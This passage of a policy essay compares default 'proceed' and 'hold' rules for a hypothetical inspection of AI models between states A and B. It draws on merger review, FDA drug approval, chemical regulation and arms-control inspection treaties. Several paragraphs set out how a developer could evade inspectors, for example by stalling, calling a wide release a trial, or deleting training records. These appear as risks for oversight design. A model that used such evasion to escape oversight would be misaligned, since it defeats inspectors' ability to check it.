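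The Commission can also stop the clock, but the regulation allows this only in exceptional cases, when a company is responsible for missing information and the Commission has had to demand it by formal decision or order an inspection. Stopping the clock seems to have become fairly normal. Dechert reports that the Commission did so in both of the second-phase reviews that ended in 2025, and also agreed extensions with the companies in one of them.

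Much of the delay comes before the clock starts. The first phase begins only once the Commission has a complete notification, and companies usually discuss a draft with officials beforehand. In 2025 these discussions averaged ten months in the cases that ended with commitments in the first phase, whose formal limit is 35 working days. The two second-phase cases took 15.5 months on average, 8.4 of them before notification. Deemed approval is probably part of the reason, because an authority that loses a case by missing a deadline will want most of the work done before the clock starts. If A and B adopted the European rule, they should expect long arguments about whether the company's submission was complete on day 0.

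These limits still apply in 2026. According to Dechert, two first-phase cases that ended in the spring each used the standard 35 working days and took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision. In April, the Commission published draft guidelines that would change how it judges mergers but not the deadlines. Dechert thinks the broader analysis could take more time.

### What it costs to close early

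The American statute sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation, and the government raises that figure for inflation. At the unadjusted rate, companies that closed a merger 30 days early would risk a penalty of up to $300,000. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its total annual turnover, or €1 billion for a company with turnover of €10 billion. Under the EU regulation, an early merger is also legally valid only if the Commission eventually approves it.

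For an AI developer with billions in revenue, a month's lead could easily be worth more than the American penalty, even at several times the statutory rate. A fine on the European scale would be large enough to matter. But the Commission fines companies under its own law, and B has no such authority over a company in A. A's government would have to collect the fine from its own developer, perhaps for a launch the government had privately welcomed.

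### A and B under the two rules

Suppose A and B copy the American procedure. The company submits its model on day 0, and B's inspectors need 35 days but have 30. If B does nothing, the company may deploy on day 30, and B can still pursue an objection afterwards. If B asks for more material on day 26 and the company supplies it on day 44, the earliest deployment date moves to day 74, although B could allow deployment as soon as its inspectors finish. The company might instead withdraw and refile on day 30, which would give B until day 60.

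Under the European rule, 25 working days are 35 calendar days if there are no public holidays, so B would finish on the last day of the first phase. If the inspectors needed three more weeks, B could open the second phase and clear the model on day 56. It could also leave the file untouched until day 161. The table gives the earliest date the company could deploy without a decision from B.

| What B does | American procedure | European procedure |
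|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 30; B may still object | Day 35; the model counts as approved |
| Extends the review once, then nothing | Day 74, if the company answers on day 44 | Day 161 |
| Uses every extension, with the company's consent where the rules require it | No fixed date | Day 224, plus any time for which B stops the clock |

At the pace assumed earlier, A's developers would have finished ten newer models by day 224, so the model under inspection might be nearly worthless by then. A merger can still go ahead after such a wait if the companies planned for it.

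Under a simple proceed rule, A could gain by obstructing the inspection until the clock ran out. Both merger procedures solve this problem. A company that withholds material from an American agency delays the start of its own second waiting period, and withholding it from the Commission may stop the clock, so obstruction mostly hurts the company. However, rules like these let B gain time by asking for more than it needs.

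### Where the comparison breaks down

American law can let a merger close when the review period expires without approval because a court can sometimes undo the merger later, though this is not easy. Applied Antitrust (2026), a course text, explains that the buyer may by then have dismissed key staff, sold facilities and ended research programmes, so an order to sell the business may not restore competition. This is why the law requires review before closing.

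A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a merger is to undo, so it is reasonable to let the company proceed while B keeps the right to object. But no court can recall published weights. For them, the right to object would be nearly useless, and a deemed approval after one missed deadline would allow a permanent release.

Courts also settle disputes between the agencies and the companies. An American agency that runs out of time can ask a judge to stop the merger, and the company can defend itself there. In Europe, companies can challenge the Commission's formal demands for information before the Court of Justice. No court has authority over both A and B, so unless they create a joint body to settle disputes, B's objection will be either a veto or a complaint that A can ignore.

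That also makes it doubtful that timing agreements would work between A and B. Merging companies sign these agreements largely because an agency that runs short of time may sue, and a lawsuit can take longer than the month or two an agreement usually adds to the statutory wait. A's company has little reason to give B more time if B can only complain. If B has a veto, the company will agree to almost any extension, so its consent means little.

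Finally, a competition authority does not usually sell the same products as the companies it reviews. China's reviews of American chip mergers come close to being an exception. But the FTC gains no market share when a merger is late, whereas B's own developers might gain from every week that A's model waits. The averages of nine to twelve months come from American agencies with no such commercial motive, and much of that time was spent collecting documents that an AI inspection might not need. The averages are poor forecasts of how long B would take, but they show that a review can run well past its statutory deadline even when the reviewer has no commercial motive for delay.

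## What have deadlines done in drug and chemical approval?

The US Congress switched from a proceed rule to a hold rule for new drugs in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016. These changes give a better idea of what a default does than merger review can. However, each time Congress also raised the standard that a product had to meet, so the effect of the default is hard to isolate.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

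In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

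Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the application for thalidomide a month later. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The drug was already on sale in Europe. Reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day of every application, because a drug would be approved automatically if everyone forgot its file. She understood that this had happened once.

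Kelsey could also declare the application incomplete. This neither approved nor rejected it, and gave the agency another 60 days, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. She had to list specific deficiencies in a letter. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a physician each reviewed the file, and any one of them could hold it up. All three found problems. The company, Richardson-Merrell, had mistranslated parts of German studies, the animal tests left it unclear how well the body absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than research. The company sent more material, which the reviewers also found incomplete. The 60-day clock restarted several times, the FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

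Early in 1961 Kelsey read in a British journal that patients who took thalidomide for a long time could develop painful and perhaps irreversible nerve damage. She asked Merrell for more evidence on this, and later on use in pregnancy. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but would not carry out a study. On 30 November 1961 the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, 18 months after filing it under a 60-day rule.

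So a proceed rule can work as a hold for as long as the reviewer can name something missing. Kelsey used this power well, but she did not know about the birth defects. She later said her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. A reviewer who wanted to delay a competitor could have written much the same letters. Merrell's representative was frustrated because sedatives sold best at Christmas and the company was about to miss a second Christmas season.

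The old rule also gave applicants a reason to keep quiet about faults. When approval comes automatically on day 60, a company that finds a fault on day 55 has a strong incentive to wait a week before mentioning it. Kelsey pointed out that a problem disclosed the day after approval was a very different matter, because withdrawing a drug was a tedious procedure. In May 1961 she wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it properly. The company's representative said he had learned of it from the same journal, and the FDA never established negligence.

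Thalidomide reached some American patients despite the hold on sales. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, telling some of them that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much with records. Until April 1962 the FDA believed that only thirty or forty doctors had it. The agency eventually linked ten cases of limb defects to these supplies, and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained abroad. An AI developer could similarly give a model on hold to a thousand people and call them testers.

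The FDA's short official biography, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, credits the near-disaster with helping to pass a bill that was already before Congress. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA 180 days to decide instead of 60 and ended automatic approval. If the FDA misses the deadline now, the drug stays off the market.

### Two defaults for one drug

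American law applies a proceed rule to a new drug first and a hold rule some years later. Under the proceed rule, a company that wants to try the drug on people for the first time files an application with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a "clinical hold".

| | First trial in people | Sale to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 30 days from filing | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs |
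| If the FDA has not acted by then | The trial may begin | The company keeps waiting |
| What the FDA must do to change this | Order a hold and explain it | Approve the drug |

The FDA can reverse the default by imposing a clinical hold if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk or the company has supplied too little information to judge that risk. The company then cannot start the trial until the agency agrees, but the agency must answer within 30 days once the company has dealt with every point. An inspection agreement could use almost the same wording, including the 30-day limit for B to answer the company's reply.

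The difference between the two stages makes sense. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to the risk, and the doctors watching them closely can stop it within hours. A drug on general sale may reach millions before anyone notices a pattern of harm. By the same reasoning, a proceed rule would suit a small, closely watched release of an AI model better than a public one. But thalidomide's distribution to a thousand doctors suggests that any such rule should limit the number of users, or companies will stretch the definition of a trial.

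### The rush before the deadline

The 180-day limit set in 1962 did not keep reviews short. Through the 1970s and 1980s, patients' groups and companies complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about its rejections. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to finish 90% of reviews within a set time, at first 12 months for a standard drug and 6 months for a priority one. Congress cut the standard limit to 10 months in 1997.

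*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that a drug was not released when its review ran late, but that repeated lateness could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadlines therefore gave the agency a reason to finish on time while keeping the hold rule, under which a drug waits until its review is finished.

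In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study of the results with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time, and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

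The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, said that the FDA's records had missed others, and published a correction with his data.

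KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures. In the first version, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 3% of the others. After the correction it was 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226. The odds are the share with a problem divided by the share without one, so on these rounded figures the odds ratio fell from about 5.3 to about 3.4:

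(0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.4

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying three or four drugs can change the result considerably.

The 2011 study used more data, and its evidence on timing comes from 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After 1992, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. When Congress shortened the standard limit from 12 months to 10, the peak for standard drugs moved to the tenth month. It is hard to explain this pattern without the deadlines.

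In the study's sample of drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved within two months of the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they could be approved near the deadline and have more safety problems later even if the deadline had no effect. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status, and also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before 1992. The association remained, though an observational study cannot rule out every difference between the groups.

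Other researchers have disagreed about how robust this finding is. A 2017 *JAMA* analysis of 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 found that those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). Treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so a quick review is not necessarily careless, though these were perhaps the easy cases. But *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two papers, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge the original finding.

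Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern where there was no official deadline. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. The researchers suggest that officials like to finish pending work before the new year. They also caution that the net effect on patients is unknown, because hurrying might do some good if regulators are normally too cautious.

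The bunching of decisions before deadlines is well established, and it probably harms safety, though how much is uncertain. The bunching occurred under a hold rule, so reviewers could always have taken more time without releasing the product. Negotiators who choose a hold rule for AI and add a firm deadline to prevent stalling should expect some hasty decisions just before the deadline.

B's haste might not favour the developer. Cohen and colleagues think that hurried drug regulators lean towards approval because the public counts approvals, and patients and companies press for more of them. Nobody in B would praise an inspector for clearing A's models, so with a day left, B's team would more likely object to whatever it had not finished. We can learn little about such objections from the drug studies, because they include only approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal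 just before the deadline often only returns the work to the company and carries much less risk for the agency's reputation.

### Chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applied a proceed rule to industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. If the agency did not act in that time, or in an extension of up to another 90 days, the company could start.

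The law didn't require the company to test the chemical first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. By then the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the roughly 32,000 new chemicals submitted, or 11%. To order tests, the EPA had to show either that a chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests, or that people would be exposed to a great deal of it.

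The thalidomide application had been subject to the same kind of default, with a very different result. Kelsey could send back a file because the evidence was poor, whereas the EPA often had no right to expect much evidence. An AI agreement that copied the 1976 chemicals law would give B's inspectors a 90-day deadline and only the information the developer chose to share.

Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may make it. The agency can find that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, or it can restrict the chemical, require tests or ban it. The limit is still 90 days, with the same possible extension. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting for a decision.

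When the law took effect, the EPA restarted the review period for chemicals already under review, and by January 2017 more than 600 were waiting, about twice its usual caseload. In August 2017 it announced that it had cleared the backlog. Environmental groups replied that it had done so partly by examining only the uses that manufacturers said they intended. The GAO found in 2023 that the agency had completed fewer than 10% of its reviews since 2017 within 90 days. In May 2025 the EPA counted 504 new chemicals past the legal time limit.

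The chemical industry argues that these delays drive new products abroad and keep older, sometimes more harmful chemicals in use. Health and environmental groups reply that reviews were fast under the old system because the agency hardly examined anything, and that Congress should give it enough staff to do what the law now requires. Both arguments have merit. A hold protects people only from the new product, so if the old one is worse, the wait does not make them safer. But the default is not the only cause of the backlog, because the 2016 law also gave the agency far more to decide about each chemical.

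The pressure to finish continued after automatic permission ended. In 2021 several EPA scientists alleged that managers had pushed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals so that the chemicals would be approved faster. The agency's inspector general later found that managers had retaliated against some of the scientists.

Before 2016, the 90-day limit was a real one because the company could start work when it ran out. Afterwards it became a target that the agency usually missed, since the only automatic penalty was a refund. The FDA, which could lose much more in fees, mostly met its targets but seems to have rushed some decisions as a result. If A and B wanted a hold rule with a deadline that B would respect, they would need a penalty that hurts B, and refunding an inspection fee would not.

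### Permission now, proof later

In 1992 the FDA also introduced accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug for a serious disease before the company has shown that it helps them live longer or better. The company only has to show an effect on something that may predict such a benefit, like the size of a tumour. In return, it must complete further trials while the drug is on sale. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, finds that more than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 took this route.

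Most of the proof does arrive, at least for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA had converted 33 to full approval, and 11 had been withdrawn. The other 8 were still on sale under accelerated approval at least four years later. The FDA had taken some safety action after approval, such as adding a warning, for 69% of the drugs, so the early evidence had been incomplete on safety as well as benefit.

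Drug companies are often late with the research they promise to do after approval. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that, among accelerated approvals with unfinished confirming trials, about a third had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Companies did no better with ordinary drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

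When a later trial fails, withdrawing the drug's approval takes still more time. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after a trial found that women taking it did not live longer. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 to 2023, although its trial had failed by 2019.

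Once a company is selling a drug under accelerated approval, it earns nothing extra by finishing the confirmatory trial quickly, and it may lose those sales if the result is bad. Patients are also less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

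An AI agreement could contain a similar bargain, in which the developer releases the model on day 30 and the inspectors finish afterwards. Testing a model after release is much easier than running a drug trial, because it needs no patients and the inspectors can do most of it themselves. But the developer would still have little reason to help them, and by then it would have paying customers. The lesson of the 2022 reform is that the inspectors should have the access they need before the model is released, because a promise to provide it later is worth much less.

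### From molecules to models

Some researchers have asked whether AI should have this kind of approval system, mostly for a government regulating its own companies. *Certified Safe* is optimistic about the idea and proposes a scheme based mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and on experiments that could show the model meets each one. The developer could deploy the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

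Agreeing on the tests in advance would solve part of the thalidomide problem. If B's inspectors had to list what they needed while the model was still in training, they could not easily find a new gap on day 59. But B would then learn about the model months before release, which a host state may not want. An inspector might also have good reason to ask for more after seeing the results, as Kelsey did when a report on nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy.

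Carpenter, who studied the drug deadlines, and Ezell are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to veto what comes next, and they list the conditions that have made it workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, because a molecule stays the same after approval. It knows which companies are developing drugs and can see that they are running trials. It also has a good idea of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for instance, is common enough that doctors know how to measure it and statisticians can estimate its probability from a large trial.

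AI meets these conditions only in part. A developer or customer can change what a model can do by retraining it slightly or connecting it to new software, and it is then unclear whether the inspectors' approval still applies. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, so there are no past cases to calculate the risk from. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are perhaps the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions. They do not think these obstacles are permanent, and note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

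A default rule that holds a model until its inspection is finished needs a standard for deciding when it is finished. A drug reviewer can say that a trial of 3,000 patients was large enough, but an AI inspector may have no comparable standard and could go on testing indefinitely in good faith.

A ten-month review is also short compared with the life of a successful drug, which may sell for decades. For developers who finish a model every three weeks, holding every model for review with a generous target time, as drug regulators do, would be close to a ban on their best models.

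Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have reason to behave well in front of the regulator, because their profits depend on future approvals. This incentive might work even better for AI. A developer with a new model every few weeks would face B's inspectors far more often than a drug company faces the FDA, and if it hid something, it would soon face the consequences. But the same dependence would discourage it from complaining when B was stalling, since its next model would go to the same inspectors.

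## What do treaties do while an inspection or a consent is pending?

Companies have to let their own country's regulators in, but states can refuse foreign inspectors. Treaties therefore have to settle whether an inspection goes ahead if nobody reaches a decision, and whether the inspected activity must wait in the meantime. These defaults are separate, so a treaty can be strict on one and lenient on the other.

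### Who has to win the vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory if it suspects a breach. The request goes to an Executive Council, which has 41 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Under Article IX of the convention, the inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 members, three quarters of the Council, vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*).

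The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default, under which an on-site inspection starts only if it is approved. A state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request one, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for it within 96 hours. Twenty-two members could therefore prevent an inspection by abstaining.

Once the inspection is under way, the default changes to letting it continue. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval. They then continue unless a majority of the Council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end the inspection. If they need more than 60 days, they can ask for up to 70 more, but the extension requires 26 votes in favour.

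The inspectors' methods also become more intrusive in stages. They may photograph the area, measure radiation, take samples and listen for aftershocks before the progress report, but they may use techniques such as ground-penetrating radar only after it. Drilling needs a separate majority vote. An AI agreement could similarly let B's inspectors query the model from the first day, but see training records only after showing in an interim report why they needed them. A would then reveal less about models that raised no concern.

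The voting rules are harder to borrow because A and B would have one vote each, so every disputed vote would be a tie. According to Wasil and colleagues, the joint commission of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, decided by consensus, so either side could block a decision. In an agreement between two states, the default rule decides every dispute that they cannot settle themselves.

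### From the border to the site

The two treaties also set very different timetables.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | 31 of 41 can stop it, within 12 hours | 30 of 51 must approve it, within 96 hours |
| Notice before the team arrives | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
| Arrival in the country | As soon as possible | Within 6 days of the request |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of arrival | Work begins within 72 hours of arrival |
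| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days, or 130 with an extension |

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for challenge inspections under that treaty. The clock starts when the team reaches an agreed point of entry, such as an airport. By hour 12, the host state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. By hour 24, it must accept the boundary that the accusing state has drawn around the site or propose another that contains it. By hour 36, it must have brought the team to the boundary. If the two states still disagree about the boundary 72 hours after that, the host's version is used. The host must let the inspectors inside by hour 108, and they finish about eight days after reaching the point of entry.

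Each dispute thus has a time limit and a default result if the limit passes. A and B could write similar rules for disputes over how many queries B may run or which documents it may read. They would need more time for the inspection itself, since 84 hours is a tenth of the 35 days in the invented case.

The convention also lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. A similar limit on analysis might suit AI if B's tests could report only whether a model passed. But logging off the computers would leave inspectors unable to examine the model.

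### Why nobody has used these procedures

The test ban treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) describes a system that combines on-site inspections with a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Most of the stations already operate, but no state can request an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

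States have been able to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. In July 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported that none had ever done so. States had instead asked it for ad hoc missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says that the convention's drafters had a different political environment in mind.

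Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, give a more specific reason. States tend not to request a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. Syria, which Russia supported, is an example. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the three countries should have requested an inspection.

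One of the three sites was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, which OPCW inspectors had already visited under a special decision of the Council. On 19 January 2017, the inspectors gave notice that they would visit on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and let them in on 25 February, 37 days after the notice, but they did not inspect every area. They found no breach on that visit or on a second one in November, but the three governments still bombed the centre. Another probable reason for not asking for an inspection, then, is that a government that has made up its mind gains little from one, and a clean result would help the accused.

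Even if a state did request an inspection, the inspectors might be late. The 108 hours start only when they reach the point of entry, and by the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named a point of entry. Another 20 had given no usable answer about visas for inspectors. B's inspectors could be delayed a week in the same way before any time limit began, so an AI agreement should settle visas and equipment lists before the first model is ready.

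Under an AI agreement, B would inspect every covered model, so it could begin an inspection without accusing anyone. But under a proceed rule, it could stop a release only by objecting, which is much closer to an accusation. The record under the chemical weapons treaty gives some reason to doubt that states will use such a right against a powerful country. They might be less reluctant over AI, since the United States and China already accuse each other quite freely about it.

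### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. An annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* set out the deal's slower procedure for suspicious places that Iran had not declared.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. If the two did not agree within 14 days of that request, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants had up to 7 days to advise, by consensus or by five votes, on what Iran should do. Iran then had 3 days to do it, so the process could take up to 24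 days from the access request. The United States and its European partners held five of the eight seats, so they could win the vote without Russia, China or Iran.

Critics compared this with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections they had hoped for, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections*. A letter in The Washington Times (2015) argued that Iran could stall for months, because the 24 days did not begin until the request for clarification had failed. The deal's text partly supports this argument, since it sets no time limit for Iran's explanation. But the IAEA decided whether the explanation was good enough, so it could have ended a long correspondence.

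Supporters and analysts also described the last step differently. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by NIAC, an Iranian-American group that defended the deal, called the Commission's decision binding and said a refusal would let the United States reimpose sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that the Commission could only "advise" on the necessary means. The annex does say that Iran "would implement" them, but inspectors could not force their way in on day 25.

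How much Iran could have hidden in 24 days depends on what it was hiding. The American government told critics that laboratories can detect traces of uranium long after the equipment is gone. This is a good answer for an enrichment plant but a much weaker one for work that needs no uranium. The deal also banned some work of that kind, including computer models of nuclear explosions, which anyone could delete in an afternoon.

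AI inspections would face the same difficulty, because a developer can delete training records or copy weights to another building and leave almost no trace. It would be less likely to hide the model itself, because it wants to sell it. If A and B adopted the 24-day procedure and let a 30-day clock run meanwhile, a dispute over access could leave B's inspectors with six days. A and B could stop the clock during such disputes to protect inspection time, and require the developer to preserve its records from the day it submits the model to protect evidence. The chemical convention's duty to log departing vehicles also helps protect evidence.

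### The plant keeps running

None of these procedures requires the inspected state to stop what it is doing. During a challenge inspection, checks at the site's exits must not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal operation. The test ban treaty requires inspectors to keep interference with normal operations to a minimum. The Iranian access procedure has no provision for suspending the suspected activity during the 24 days.

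New START is an example of this default when inspections stop altogether. The United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that both countries said they would still keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, although neither could properly check the other. Neither country was required to take missiles out of service when an inspection was overdue. The treaty expired in early 2026.

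This default makes sense because most chemical plants make lawful products and most suspicions are unproven. If an accusation were enough to close a plant, states could shut down each other's industry. Letting a plant run for another week also does limited harm. It may produce more of a banned substance, but inspectors can still find the substance and the state can still destroy it. This reasoning does not apply to published model weights, which nobody can recall.

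Arms control has a few rules that put an activity on hold until it is approved. Under the Iran deal, Iran could not develop or use certain detonation systems, even for non-nuclear purposes, unless the Joint Commission approved. It also needed approval to work on enrichment with any other country. Neither provision set a date after which silence would count as approval. But these activities have few civilian uses, so a long wait does little harm, whereas a long wait for an advanced AI model would do more.

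### When silence is not consent

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, an environmental treaty, offers a closer parallel to a hold on deployment. It covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The exporter must notify the importing state before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment. That state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receipt to decide. If it misses either deadline, its silence "shall not imply its consent" (Centre for International Law, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000).

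Days the importing state spends waiting for more information don't count toward the 270 days. The state can also extend the deadline by a "defined period", and the protocol sets no maximum for this. It must give reasons for every decision except unconditional approval, and it may refuse even if the science is uncertain. It may also choose a more lenient procedure at the outset, under which the shipment can go ahead after at least 90 days without written consent. Organisms for "contained use", such as in a laboratory, are exempt from the procedure, much as internal use of an AI model would be exempt from a rule on deployment.

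*An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a legal commentary from the international conservation body IUCN, says that negotiators argued at length about how to treat an importing state's failure to respond. They wrote the rule that silence is not consent largely to protect countries that might be unable to answer in time, and did not mean it to permit open-ended delay. An importing state that misses the 270-day deadline breaks its obligation, but the shipment still has no consent.

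The guide also notes that the protocol does not explicitly forbid a shipment without written consent or require the exporting state to hold it back. For crops imported as food, a parallel article says that silence does not imply consent "or refusal". The article on seeds omits "or refusal", so one could argue that silence there does amount to a refusal. The guide advises countries to remove the doubt in their own laws. An AI agreement could do so with one sentence requiring A to prevent deployment if B has not decided.

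That sentence would restrict A much more than the protocol restricts an exporter. Under the protocol, an importing state controls what crosses its own border, but not what farmers plant in the exporting country. Copied exactly, the rule would let B keep A's model out of B, which B can already do. A hold under an inspection agreement would also keep the model from customers in A, and the protocol is no precedent for that. A limit of 270 days would also be far too long for AI. The protocol does not protect every late decision from challenge either, since European countries lost a trade case in 2006 over slow approvals of modified crops.

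### Who does the inspecting

The arms control database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden contains 99 verification mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by who carries out the check. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements among several states, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, and an international body carried out the checks in the rest.

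International bodies were responsible for only 21% of the mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges to a state's compliance. States seem to prefer a neutral inspector when an inspection begins with an accusation. The figures count treaty provisions, not actual inspections. One treaty can also contribute several mechanisms, so the 95% does not represent 61 independent decisions. Even so, the pattern suggests that under a US-China agreement, the two countries would inspect each other's models.

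This makes the chemical convention's default risky to copy. The convention lets inspectors in almost automatically, but it bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused from the team. The accuser may send an observer, whom the host can refuse. If A and B kept the automatic inspection and dropped the neutral team, officials of a commercial and military rival could enter A's laboratories almost on demand. A would then have good reason to insist on tighter limits on access, which would make the inspection less likely to finish before the deadline.

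A and B could hire neutral inspectors, but they would struggle to find them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the best candidates would also be American or Chinese, and a rule like the convention's would exclude them.

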